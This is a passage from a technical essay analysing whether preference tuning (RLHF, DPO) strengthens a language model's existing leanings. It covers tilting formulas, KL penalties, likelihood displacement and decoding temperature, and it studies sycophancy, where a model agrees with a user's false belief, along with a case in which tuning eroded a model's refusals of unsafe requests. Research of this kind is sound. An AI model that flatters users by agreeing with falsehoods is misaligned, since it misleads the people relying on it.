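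Some amplification can also be defended. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the public preference dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. If nearly everyone would agree on the better answer after careful thought, amplifying the majority view removes the errors, much as a majority vote does. This defence works for questions with a right answer but is much weaker for matters of taste or politics.

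### What collapses in "preference collapse"

Two other papers, both with "collapse" in their titles, may seem to suggest that the objective strengthens a model's own leanings. Both rely on the tilting formula above.

In Xiao and colleagues' example, the public prefers apples to oranges 70 to 30, but the tuned model favours apples 90 to 10. This can happen in two ways. At β = 1, the tuned model's odds are the raters' odds times the reference policy's odds, so a reference policy that already favoured apples by about 79 to 21 would produce the result. An evenly split reference policy would also produce it if β were about 0.39, but then the weak penalty alone would cause the shift, with no contribution from the model's leaning. Xiao and colleagues' argument concerns the model's leaning.

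The tuned model is biased relative to its raters, because it favors apples at 90% when only 70% of the raters do. But only the raters' own preference raised that figure from the reference policy's 79%. If the raters had been indifferent, it would have stayed at 79%.

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the reference policy almost never gives one of the answers, so the tuned model almost never gives it either. If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, no reward can raise it. Otherwise, the outcome depends on β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. If the reference policy favours one answer by 99 to 1 and raters prefer the other by 70 to 30, the tuned model still gives the first answer 97.7% of the time at β = 1, but only 2% of the time at β = 0.1. Preference collapse is therefore mainly a risk when the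 penalty is strong, while a weak penalty can amplify small rater majorities.

The experimental evidence for preference collapse is limited as evidence about leanings, because it compares individual texts, whereas a leaning depends on the total probability of all the texts on each side. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and compared the reference policy's probabilities for the two texts. In most pairs one text was vastly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that this is largely because of length, since a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words and so shrinks as the text grows. A model that is evenly split on a question could still assign one short answer a million times the probability of one long one.

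GX-Chen and colleagues work mainly with reinforcement learning, where a program or a reward model scores each answer, and they describe two separate problems. One is that small differences in reward produce huge differences in probability. With β = 0.001, which they call a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally likely before tuning. Tuning amplifies rater majorities in the same way.

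The other problem concerns answers with equal rewards, such as two correct solutions to a maths problem. In a toy experiment, one correct answer was 15 times as likely as the other both before and after training. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to end up with a high probability. But the result counts against the sharpening argument, because the objective preserved the existing imbalance without increasing it. Their remedy confirms this, since it works by exactly cancelling the reference policy's influence. It adds β·ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)] to the reward for each good answer y, where z is the most likely good answer.

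Tuning can appear to strengthen a bias even when it leaves the ratio of biased to unbiased answers unchanged. Suppose a reference policy gives a biased answer 15% of the time, an unbiased one 1% of the time, and an irrelevant reply the other 84%. Raters are indifferent between the biased and unbiased answers but mark down irrelevant replies. If tuning removes the irrelevant replies, biased answers rise from 15% to 94% of all outputs but are still 15 times as common as unbiased ones. A researcher would therefore record a sixfold increase if they measured biased answers as a share of all outputs, but no change if they compared them only with unbiased answers.

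A KL penalty can keep every answer possible and still leave some very unlikely to appear in a few hundred samples. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under this penalty the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero, as long as the reference policy does, and concludes that the model can't collapse. The proof is sound, but it allows probabilities such as 0.0001% and 10⁻⁴³.

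### Separating entropy from closeness to the reference policy

The KL penalty's two purposes, preserving variety and keeping the model close to the reference policy, correspond to two terms:

−β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·H(π) − β·H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(y)·ln π_ref(y), which is high when the tuned model writes text that the reference policy finds unlikely. Both have the weight β. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

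average reward + α·H(π) − β·H(π, π_ref)

The exact solution is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α)·exp(r(y)/α)

Here the reference policy can have an exponent other than one. When α = β, the exponent is one and the method is ordinary RLHF or DPO. When α is half of β, the exponent is 2, so training with indifferent raters would double the model's log-odds, and a 60% leaning would become 69%. The sharpening argument would therefore be correct about this objective when α is smaller than β. Slocum and colleagues instead set α larger than β, which would weaken the leaning if raters were indifferent. With α twice as large as β, 60% would become 55%.

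The solution can be rewritten as the ordinary DPO solution raised to the power β/α, so the reward is scaled by the same factor as the reference policy's leaning. This is why Slocum and colleagues compare α/β to a temperature. With β = 0.1 and an evenly split reference policy, an answer that 80% of raters prefer gets a probability of 99.9999% when α is 0.1, 99.9% when α is 0.2, and 80%, matching the raters, when α is 1.

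This temperature applies to whole answers. The usual temperature setting applies to one word at a time, so a high setting makes unlikely words more likely at every step. One bad word leads to another, and the text soon becomes incoherent. Soft Preference Learning rescales the probability of each complete text once, so the order of texts from most to least likely stays the same. Slocum and colleagues compared two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. The DPO model kept reusing the same name, gender and family relationship. Sampling it at a temperature of 1.4 produced more variety but also strings of non-words. The Soft Preference Learning model, at a global temperature of 2, produced similarly varied stories that were mostly readable.

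In multiple-choice tests of a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, further training with DPO made the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to the options, a worse guide to its accuracy. Raising α above β made confidence a better guide than it had been before this training. This is good evidence that the balance between the two weights affects how concentrated a trained model's choices are in practice. It is not evidence that DPO sharpens a model's own leanings, because raters did have preferences on the chat and reasoning tasks in the preference data, and shifting the model toward those preferences would also raise its confidence.

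Removing the reference policy altogether to avoid carrying over its leanings is impractical. Xiao and colleagues tried a penalty with only the entropy term, weighted at 1, so that the model should match the raters' shares exactly. On a small model, OPT-1.3B, the output's perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is word by word, was 2,344, against 7 for ordinary RLHF. The reward model had seen only sensible answers and could not score nonsense reliably. They then kept the reference policy as a check on texts it considers unlikely. By their measure, this brought the two models they tested 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than ordinary RLHF did.

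### Sharpening can favour the minority side

Suppose some other part of training does apply power sharpening to a model. According to Premise 2, this strengthens the side that is ahead, which is true when each side consists of a single answer. But written answers can be phrased in many ways, and sharpening acts on the individual phrasings.

Imagine that a model gives the biased answer 60% of the time, spread evenly over 100 phrasings, and the unbiased answer 40% of the time, always in the same words. Each biased phrasing has a probability of 0.6%, and the single unbiased phrasing has 40%. With γ = 2, every probability is squared and then rescaled:

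- The biased side has 100 × 0.006² = 0.0036.
- The unbiased side has 0.4² = 0.16.

After rescaling, the unbiased phrasing has about 98% of the probability, and the model has lost nearly all of its entropy. The share of biased output has fallen from 60% to about 2%, although the raters did nothing to cause the change.

More generally, if the two sides have total probabilities P and Q, spread evenly over m and n phrasings, sharpening changes the log-odds from ln(P/Q) to

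γ·ln(P/Q) − (γ − 1)·ln(m/n)

The more phrasings the leading side has, the less it gains from sharpening. In the 60/40 example with γ = 2, the biased side loses its lead once it has more than 2.25 times as many phrasings as the other. With three phrasings against one, it falls from 60% to 43%. Stronger sharpening lowers the threshold towards 1.5, and in the limit the model always gives its single most likely phrasing, whichever side that is on. Tilting with a flat reward has no such effect, because it leaves the probability of every phrasing unchanged.

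The result also depends on whether the sharpening happens word by word or over whole answers. If the model's first word commits it to a side and the 100 phrasings diverge only afterwards, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 shifts the choice of first word from 60/40 to 69/31, so the biased side gains. Squaring the probabilities of the same model's complete answers instead gives the unbiased side 98%. If the biased phrasings all begin with different words, sampling at 0.5 also gives the unbiased side 98%.

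The formula suggests that the apparent effect of sharpening could depend on how a bias test collects answers. On a multiple-choice question where the model replies with one letter, each option has one phrasing, so sharpening can only help the option that is already most likely. If the question calls for a written answer, sharpening would favor a stock reply that the model nearly always words the same way over a more common opinion that it words differently each time.

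## Which mechanisms could sharpen outputs in practice?

The exact solution of RLHF and DPO keeps a reference policy's leaning when raters are indifferent, so any sharpening has to come from elsewhere. It could come from the reward, from training that never reaches the exact solution, or from how people sample the finished model. Raters play a part in only some of these routes. Some routes also make outputs more uniform without favouring the side that was already ahead.

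### Raters who prefer familiar text

Suppose raters judge answers partly on quality and partly on how familiar the text seems, and suppose that the reference policy's log-probability is a good measure of familiarity. The reward is then

r(y) = quality(y) + λ·ln π_ref(y)

where λ is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Putting this reward into the tilting formula gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + λ/β)·exp(quality(y)/β)

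This is power sharpening with exponent γ = 1 + λ/β. If λ and β are both 0.1, γ is 2, and a 60/40 split between two equally good answers becomes 69/31. If β is 0.01 instead, γ is 11 and the split becomes 99/1.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, derive this formula and try to measure the preference. They expect raters to have it because psychologists have found that people like familiar things and tend to judge easy-to-read text as more truthful. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The team then calculated each answer's average likelihood per token (a word or piece of a word) under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

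The likelier answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on likelihood was 0.57 with Llama's probabilities and 0.65 with GLM's, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation likelier than its rival had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. The team also analysed all 28,283 pairs, controlling for correctness. The weights fell to 0.46 and 0.49, but the answers in these pairs differed more in likelihood, so the chance for an answer one standard deviation likelier rose to 64% or 65%.

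These weights can't go straight into the exponent, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the team measured the average per token. For answers of N tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals 0.57/N on the total. With β = 0.1 and 200-token answers, the exponent is 1.03, which would hardly change a 60/40 choice unless one side's wording was much more predictable than the other's. For one-token answers, the exponent would be 6.7, and 60% would become 94%. But the raters judged written answers, and the weight may be quite different for single words.

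It is also unclear how much of the effect is a taste for familiarity. The team controlled for correctness but not for length or clarity. A clumsy answer is both less likely and less helpful, so some of the measured preference may be for better answers that also happen to be more likely. In a separate check that did not control for quality, *Verbalized Sampling* compared five base models with the labels in four preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each. The base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The lowest figure is within the margin of error of 50%. Agreement was weakest on human judgments of summaries (52–56%) and somewhat higher on a dataset labelled by GPT-4 (58–60%), so AI raters may have the same preference.

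Both measurements used base models, but the sharpening in the formula requires raters to prefer outputs that are likely under the reference policy. If they instead prefer outputs that are likely under the base model, the tuned model's odds are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the base model's odds to the power λ/β. Suppose supervised fine-tuning has moved a leaning from 30% in the base model to 60% in the reference policy. With λ = β, preference tuning would bring it back down to 39%, partly restoring the base model's leaning instead of sharpening the reference policy's.

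Typicality preference, the raters' taste for likely text, fits both explanations of growing bias. It comes from the raters and reaches the model through the reward, but they needn't favour the biased answer itself. If the model had leaned the other way, the same preference could have strengthened the opposite bias. Raters with different politics would not remove the effect unless they also had less taste for familiar text. It is still unclear whether this preference accounts for much of the narrowing in real models, since Zhang and colleagues derive the link from the formula and did not train models with and without the preference.

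### Reward models with leanings of their own

In RLHF, the reward can favour familiar answers even if the raters don't, because the reward model starts out as a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examined what that starting point contributes. The researchers had ten leading open reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used psychologists' word lists to compare the scores of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", with those of words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

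On 27 positively worded versions of the prompt, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The order was reversed on 27 negative versions, which asked for things like "the worst thing ever". The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. When one developer trained a Llama reward model and a Gemma reward model on the same preference data, the Llama model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma model to variants of "Love".

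To rule out other differences between published reward models, the team trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. The choice of preference dataset made little difference. A larger dataset reduced the differences between models, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 preference pairs. In another group's Llama and Gemma reward models, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group used a method designed to preserve the original network's abilities.

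The same split appeared in the probabilities the pretrained language models gave to these words, before any preference data. So the inherited part of the reward seems to rise with the base model's own log-probability, as the sharpening formula requires. If it does, the inherited part plays the same role as λ without any contribution from raters. Even a small remainder of it could matter when β is small. At β = 0.1, an inherited gap of 0.05 in favour of the biased answer would raise a 60% leaning towards that answer to 71%.

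The study doesn't establish that much, however. It compared the ranks of words, which don't show how large the inherited reward gaps were, and it didn't use the reward models to tune chat models. The preference data also worked against the inherited leanings, raising the scores of agency words in the Gemma model and communion words in the Llama model. This route strengthens a model's own leanings only if the reward model comes from the same family. A Gemma reward model would pull a Llama chat model towards Gemma's values. DPO has no separate reward model, so the nearest equivalent is a language model that labels the preference data, as a GPT model did for some of Olmo 3's data.

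### One label per pair

The exact solution for DPO sets the difference in implied reward between two answers at u = ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the first. Preference datasets often contain only one label for each pair, which makes p equal to 1 and u infinite. The loss on such a pair, −ln σ(u), keeps falling as u grows, from 0.31 at u = 1 to 0.00005 at u = 10. DPO therefore treats a single rater's choice as certain, even if the next rater would have chosen differently. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO and related methods for ignoring this variation in human judgments.

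Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO as an alternative to DPO. Its loss is (u − ½)², where u is β times the change in log-odds, so training can stop at the minimum, u = ½. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a small synthetic test in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it. The change at IPO's minimum can still be large. At β = 0.1 it is 5 in log-odds, enough to take a 60% leaning to 99.6% or to 1%, depending on which answer the one rater chose.

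In practice, DPO stops when its updates become too small to matter or the training schedule ends. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this by assuming that a preference pair stops affecting training once its gradient falls below a tolerance τ. His formula implies that the trained model treats a single label as if a share 1 − τ/β of raters had agreed with it. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on human preference data with plain gradient descent, and the results fitted a τ of about 0.0006. At that τ, one label would count as a 70% majority when β = 0.002 and as a 94% majority when β = 0.01.

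Kruzhilov's experiments also show that a small β does not always let the model move far from its reference policy. β multiplies the gradient in the usual DPO loss, so a very small β slows learning as well as loosening the penalty. Divergence from the reference policy peaked at 0.83 per token with β = 0.002 and was 0.54 with β = 0.01, but the model barely moved with the smallest values. Optimisers that adjust their own step sizes, such as the widely used AdamW, partly hide this effect.

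Now suppose the raters are indifferent and each pair gets one label. Each label is then random, but DPO fits it as though it were certain. The model's answers to each question become much more consistent, but they move towards the biased answer on about half of the questions and away from it on the rest. If the log-odds of the biased answer started at 0.41 on every question and moved up or down by 5, its average probability would fall from 60% to about 50%. The model would lose entropy, as in premise 1, while its average bias would shrink.

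A real network can't fit every label separately, because it uses the same weights for all questions. When many similar questions carry conflicting labels, the labels partly cancel out, which protects against this problem. But sharing weights can also make DPO rank answers wrongly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) demonstrates this with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the best answer the highest probability, 48%. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the two worse answers, the best answer got 21% and came last. The outcome depended on how often each pair came up as well as on what the raters preferred. Developers often draw pairs from the model's own outputs, so the mix of comparisons may reflect the model's leanings.

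### Probability that moves to answers nobody rated

DPO raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, but it doesn't control their combined probability. Both can become less likely as long as the losing answer falls faster, and the probability they lose goes to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

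They produced it in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred token, then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, and the main tokens that gained probability.

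| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
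| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred answer, such as the same word with a space before it, so the model's opinion didn't change. When they had similar meanings, much of the probability went to the opposite opinion. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents words. Each token has a vector, and DPO pushes the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors of the two rated tokens. For "No" and "Never", their shared negation largely cancels out, and what is left may point towards "Yes".

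The same thing happened with longer answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though no label favoured answering such requests. The rate did not fall when they left out the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations. So preference tuning can change a model's leaning a great deal in a way that reflects neither the raters' wishes nor the leaning the model started with.

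*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related process, the squeezing effect, which is closer to the sharpening argument. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which develops the same analysis, the probability lost by the rated answers concentrates on outputs the model already favours. The effect gets stronger late in training, when the rejected answers are already unlikely and DPO keeps pushing them down.

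Training against a losing answer can increase the odds a model gives one token over another, even if nobody compared the two. A language model gives every possible next token a score, which the softmax function converts into a probability. Suppose a position occurs only in the losing answer, where that answer's token has a probability of 20% and two other tokens have 50% and 30%. A gradient step that makes the losing token less likely lowers its score and raises the other scores in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.5 units for the leader and 0.3 for the runner-up. This increases the leader's log-odds over the runner-up.

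This sharpening has limits. At a position that both answers share, such as the first word, the pull towards the winning token and the push away from the losing one cancel out for all the other tokens. And if the losing answers are the model's own samples, its most likely token is also the most common one in those answers, where DPO pushes it down. Ren and Sutherland identified the sharpening in off-policy DPO, where the training answers come from a source other than the current model, such as a fixed dataset of pairs written by other models.

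*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the pattern in Pythia-410M, a small model trained on Anthropic's public preference data. The chosen and rejected answers both lost probability, while outputs the model was already confident in gained it. None of this evidence concerns social or cognitive biases, and the results differ on whether the displaced probability strengthens a leaning. In Ren and Sutherland's analysis, it went to outputs the model already favoured. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, "Yes" gained probability after fine-tuning had made "No" the likely answer.

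### Noise

Reinforcement learning is noisy because it learns from a limited number of sampled answers and imperfect scores. In a simple case that can be worked out with algebra, this noise does not favour the answers the model already gives most often, even though those answers get more chances to receive a lucky reward.

Take a question with two answers, where the model gives the biased one with probability p, and let θ = ln(p/(1−p)) be its log-odds. In the basic form of policy gradient, the method behind RLHF, the model samples an answer, receives a reward R, and changes θ in proportion to R and to the slope of that answer's log-probability. The slope is 1 − p for the biased answer and −p for the other. With step size η, the change in θ is therefore

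- η·R·(1 − p) after a biased answer, which happens with probability p;
- −η·R·p after an unbiased answer, which happens with probability 1 − p.

If the reward has nothing to do with the answer and averages R̄, the expected change is

p·η·R̄·(1 − p) − (1 − p)·η·R̄·p = 0

A model with a 60% leaning gives the biased answer 60% of the time, and each one raises θ by 0.4 units per unit of reward. The other 40% of answers each lower θ by 0.6. If both answers get the same reward, the two effects cancel exactly on average, and this holds for any leaning. For the same reason, squeezing disappears on average when DPO's losing answers are the model's own samples.

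The steps don't cancel, so separate training runs drift apart. Suppose the total drift in log-odds is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 2. Starting from 60%, half of the runs end above 60% and half below, and 42% of all runs end up favouring the other side. Runs one standard deviation from the middle end at 92% or 17%. The average across runs drops slightly, to about 56%.

Noise can still lower entropy. Skobelev and colleagues show that when separate training runs scatter around the right distribution, two answers from the same model match more often, on average, than they would under that distribution. If half of the runs end at 80/20 and half at 40/60, the average leaning is still 60/40, but two answers match 60% of the time on average, compared with 52% for a model at 60/40. They use this to analyse supervised fine-tuning, but the algebra holds for any procedure. Noise could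 therefore explain why one tuned model became more biased on one question, but not why leanings grew on many questions in run after run. Because a real network shares weights across questions, noise could have less predictable effects there than in this two-answer example, which is a reason to run experiments with random rewards.

The cancellation also requires the rewards to be unrelated to the output. In the earlier example, the model's replies are 15% biased, 1% unbiased and 84% irrelevant, and raters mark down only the irrelevant ones. In policy gradient with a separate score for each reply, the scores of the biased and unbiased replies rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the biased reply's lead grows. With no KL penalty and no noise, it goes from 15 times as likely as the unbiased reply to about 320 times as likely by the time irrelevant replies are down to 1%.

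This is sharpening between two answers that the raters value equally, and it is consistent with Sinha, Elango and Liu's argument that learning favours outcomes that are already likely. The KL penalty would eventually restore the ratio of 15, but it does so slowly when β is small, and training may end first. The ratio did stay at 15 in GX-Chen and colleagues' toy experiment, so the overshoot isn't inevitable. Its size in a language model depends on the length of training, β and the optimiser.

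### Low-temperature decoding

Sampling settings can also sharpen a model's outputs after training. A sampling temperature T below 1 is power sharpening with γ = 1/T, so when one token decides between two answers, a 60% leaning becomes 64% at T = 0.7, 69% at T = 0.5 and 88% at T = 0.2. At T = 0, the model always gives the likelier answer. Some other settings, such as top-p sampling, have a similar effect. Top-p keeps only the likeliest tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability, so a setting of 0.9 turns a 95/5 choice into 100/0.

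Decoding doesn't involve raters and affects base models as much as tuned ones, so it can't explain why a tuned model is more uniform than its base model when both are sampled the same way. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which DPO reduced variety that supervised fine-tuning had preserved. After alignment, between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers that all had essentially the same meaning. *Character-Name Concentration* concludes that the uniformity lies in the model's learned distribution, not in the decoding step. Jang and colleagues offer more direct evidence, because they found the concentration in the model's logits, the raw scores it computes before sampling.

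Low-temperature decoding adds to the other effects, whatever caused them. If a typicality preference has already doubled the log-odds, sampling at T = 0.5 doubles them again, so a leaning that was 60% in the reference policy reaches 84%. A low temperature also amplifies the raters' influence. The 52% majority that moved an evenly split model to 69% at β = 0.1 would take it to 83% at T = 0.5.

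## How do rater preferences change a model's leanings?

If raters slightly prefer the biased answer itself, preference tuning makes that answer more common, even without noise, misfitted labels or low-temperature sampling. Sycophancy is a good example because researchers can often check whether the user was wrong and whether the model agreed anyway. Shapira and colleagues worked out how a preference for agreement changes a model's behaviour and tested part of their prediction on open reward models.

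### The covariance formula

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, so that the average of g is the model's leaning towards agreement. At the exact solution,

tuned leaning − reference leaning = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance and Z, the average of exp(r/β), are both computed over answers sampled from the reference policy. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the KL penalty, so their version has exp(βr).) The formula holds because tilting multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β)/Z, a weight that averages 1 over the reference policy's answers. The tuned leaning is therefore the average of g times this weight over those answers, and subtracting the average of g leaves the covariance of g and the weight.

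For a yes/no trait such as agreement, the formula becomes

tuned leaning − reference leaning = p(1−p)·(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where p is the reference leaning, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting answers. Suppose that p is 60%, β is 0.1, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.1 higher than every correcting one. Setting the lower reward to zero gives m₁ = 2.72, m₀ = 1 and Z = 2.03. The leaning rises by 0.24 × 1.72 / 2.03, or about 20 points, to 80%. A reward gap of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of raters prefer agreement.

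The same raters have very different effects on models with different starting points:

| Reference leaning | p(1−p) | Tuned leaning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 12.5% | +7.5 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 73.1% | +23.1 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 80.3% | +20.3 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 98.1% | +3.1 |

Tilting adds a constant to the log-odds, so they change by 1 in every row. The change in percentage points is much smaller near the extremes, where p(1−p) is close to zero. The 5% and 95% rows differ only because Z is larger when more of the answers carry the higher weight.

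Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning will hardly affect a model that stays confident of the facts whatever the user believes. This does not hold when the KL penalty is weak. If 60% of raters preferred agreement, tuning at β = 0.1 would raise the rate at which a model agrees with a false belief from 1% to 37%.

Even with the same raters and starting model, tuning can make a model more or less sycophantic depending on β. Under a strong penalty (large β), agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under a weak penalty (small β), the few best-rewarded answers count for more. Suppose that agreeing answers all get a reward of 1, while the best 5% of correcting answers get 3 and the rest get 0. The averages are 1 and 0.15, and at β = 1 tuning raises a 60% leaning towards agreement to 68%. At β = 0.5 it lowers the leaning to 34%, because the best corrections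 now outweigh everything else.

### Pairs that differ on the trait

Direct evidence of whether raters favor agreement comes only from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs. If both answers agree, the rater must be choosing for some other reason, such as detail or style.

The statistic B measures the raters' bias on a prompt. It is the raters' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer over mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, B equals the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive when B is positive and large compared with the error.

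Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without making B positive. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% prefer it in the tenth, where it is absurd. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all votes. But the log-odds of a rater preferring the agreeing answer are 0.41 in each of the first nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth. These average −0.09, so agreeing answers have the lower average reward.

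Mixed pairs, which have one answer from each side, become scarce when a model already leans strongly to one side. If a developer draws both answers at random from the model, the share of mixed pairs is 2p(1−p), where p is the share of the model's answers on one side. That is 48% for a 60% leaning, 9.5% for a 95% leaning and 2% for a 99% leaning. To collect the 1,600 mixed-pair comparisons needed to detect a 52.5% rater preference, a developer would need about 3,300 random pairs at a 60% leaning and about 16,800 at 95%. Raters therefore have little chance to correct or reinforce a strong leaning.

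A strong leaning may survive preference tuning only because raters rarely saw the alternative. This isn't sharpening, since the leaning doesn't grow. The scarcity of alternatives matters less when the two answers come from different models, as they usually do on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on pairs of answers. A reward model can also apply what it learned about agreement on one prompt to another, so a prompt with no mixed pairs may still end up with a reward gap.

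### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They added a hint of the user's opinion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, already trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128 answers.

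The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar shares across the three reward models, so corrective answers scored higher on most prompts. The 30–40% is also an uncertain measure of a preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues note that the instruction to support the user may produce a more encouraging tone, which a reward model could favour in its own right, and they did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their templates, the user also suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is not a mistake.

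They then used best-of-N selection to check whether the reward gap predicts a change in behaviour. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and only the top-scoring answer counts. If the reward is unrelated to agreement, a model that agrees 60% of the time without selection will still agree 60% of the time, whatever N is. If every agreeing answer outscored every correcting one, selecting the best of four would raise that rate to 97%. If every correcting answer scored higher instead, the rate would fall to 13%.

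As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward gap had been positive and fell where the gap had been negative. The team had measured the gaps on a different model's answers, so the split between prompts didn't depend on the answers that the selection step later scored.

Power sharpening would not easily produce this reversal, because it makes the model's more common answer even more common, whatever the reward. It could explain the result only if the model already agreed more than half the time on the positive-gap prompts and less than half the time on the negative-gap prompts. This may be partly true, because a preference for typical answers would give the model's usual answer a higher reward. Comparing prompts with equal starting leanings but opposite gaps would show how much of the reversal sharpening explains.

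But best-of-N leaves the model's weights alone, so it can't cause likelihood displacement, overfitted labels or the other side effects of training. The experiment shows that a reward can move a leaning in either direction, but not what else happens in a real tuning run. Shapira and colleagues also compared a Llama 3 model before and after RLHF, and the tuned version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. Most of the reward gaps favoured correction, so their count doesn't predict this rise. Perhaps the gaps were larger on the prompts where the reward favoured sycophancy, or the reward used in training differed from the ones they measured, or training itself increased sycophancy.

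Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a training experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. They chose 20 social values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and gave an AI judge two grading rubrics for each, one favouring the value and one favouring its opposite. They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B against each rubric for 1,000 steps, using the same prompts and method, and counted how often a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

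For all 20 values, the copy whose rubric favoured the value became more sycophantic than its counterpart. The rates averaged 39.9% and 36.9%, a gap that had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. Because the two copies started out identical, sharpening the starting model's leanings can't explain the difference. But the team had picked those 20 values because an earlier screening suggested they would lead a judge to reward agreement. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. The effect was also small, even though the test was set up to find one.

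### Raters who care only about clarity

Raters can strengthen a bias without having it. Suppose that a reference policy gives the biased answer 60% of the time, and that 70% of its biased answers are clearly written, compared with 30% of its unbiased ones. Raters care only about clarity. They prefer a clear answer to an unclear one 57% of the time, a reward gap of 0.3, whichever side it takes. At β = 0.1, tuning makes each clear answer about 20 times as likely relative to an unclear one:

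| Answer | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, clear | 42% | 74.6% |
| Biased, unclear | 18% | 1.6% |
| Unbiased, clear | 12% | 21.3% |
| Unbiased, unclear | 28% | 2.5% |

The biased share rises from 60% to 76% because the model's biased answers happen to be clearer, an effect called correlated selection. If the unbiased answers had been clearer by the same margin, the same raters would have lowered the biased share to 41%.

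These raters would look biased in a simple tally, because they choose the biased answer in 53% of random mixed pairs. B is 0.12, so the quantity that Shapira and colleagues interpret as systematic bias in the raters can be positive even when no rater cares about the trait. To tell these raters from ones who favour the biased answer itself, a researcher has to look at pairs in which both answers are equally clear. Raters who care only about clarity will split evenly on those pairs, while the others will still choose the biased answer more often.

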